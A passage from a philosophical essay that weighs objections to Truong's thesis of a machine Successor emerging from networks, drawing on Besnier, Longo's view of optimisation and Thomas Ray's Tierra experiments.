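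A defender of Truong can answer that the Successor does not receive a ready-made human mind. At least one academic reading of *Le successeur de pierre* takes this line, arguing that in the novel mind and identity emerge from bodies and technologies together. This answers the charge of dualism but weakens the idea of succession. If a new kind of mind arises from the networks, with no body and no human desires, it is not obvious in what sense it continues the same intelligence rather than just coming after it. Truong needs enough continuity for the change to count as a handover, but the more continuity he claims, the more exposed he is to Besnier's criticism.

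Even if a defender could settle that, the networks would still have to produce something new, which is the argument's most vulnerable point. In his abstract in the Inalco programme, the mathematician Giuseppe Longo grants that digital systems can behave wholly unpredictably, as many physical systems do, but he distinguishes this from the novelty that living things produce. In Longo's account, the systems behind current AI mostly search for an optimum, such as the shortest path through a network or the largest number of connections. Their results may surprise everybody and still follow from the criterion that somebody set. Longo was not addressing Truong, and he left his audience to draw the comparison with animal and human thought. But if he is right, a growing network can become harder to predict without getting any closer to being a new form of life.

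Before Truong's essay appeared, the biologist Thomas Ray described Tierra in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991). Tierra was a simulated computer filled with small programs that copied themselves, with occasional random errors. Ray wrote the first program, which had 80 instructions. Its descendants included parasites he had not planned, with only 45 instructions. They had lost the ability to copy themselves and used their neighbours' copying code instead. This is evidence for Truong's view, since it shows that variation and selection among programs can produce forms that no programmer intended.

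There was also little evidence beyond this. Later in the 1990s Ray ran Tierra across a network of computers, hoping for a growth in complexity like the Cambrian explosion, but it did not happen. He had also had to design a special instruction set, because random changes usually break ordinary software. On the actual internet, programmers make nearly all the useful changes, and they keep the programs that serve somebody's purpose. Such software evolves more like wheat under farmers than like wild grass. Wheat has spread over much of the world without anyone planning the whole process, and people now depend on it, but it has not replaced them. There is no known reply from Truong to this objection. He would need to show how selection by human users could become independent of what people want.
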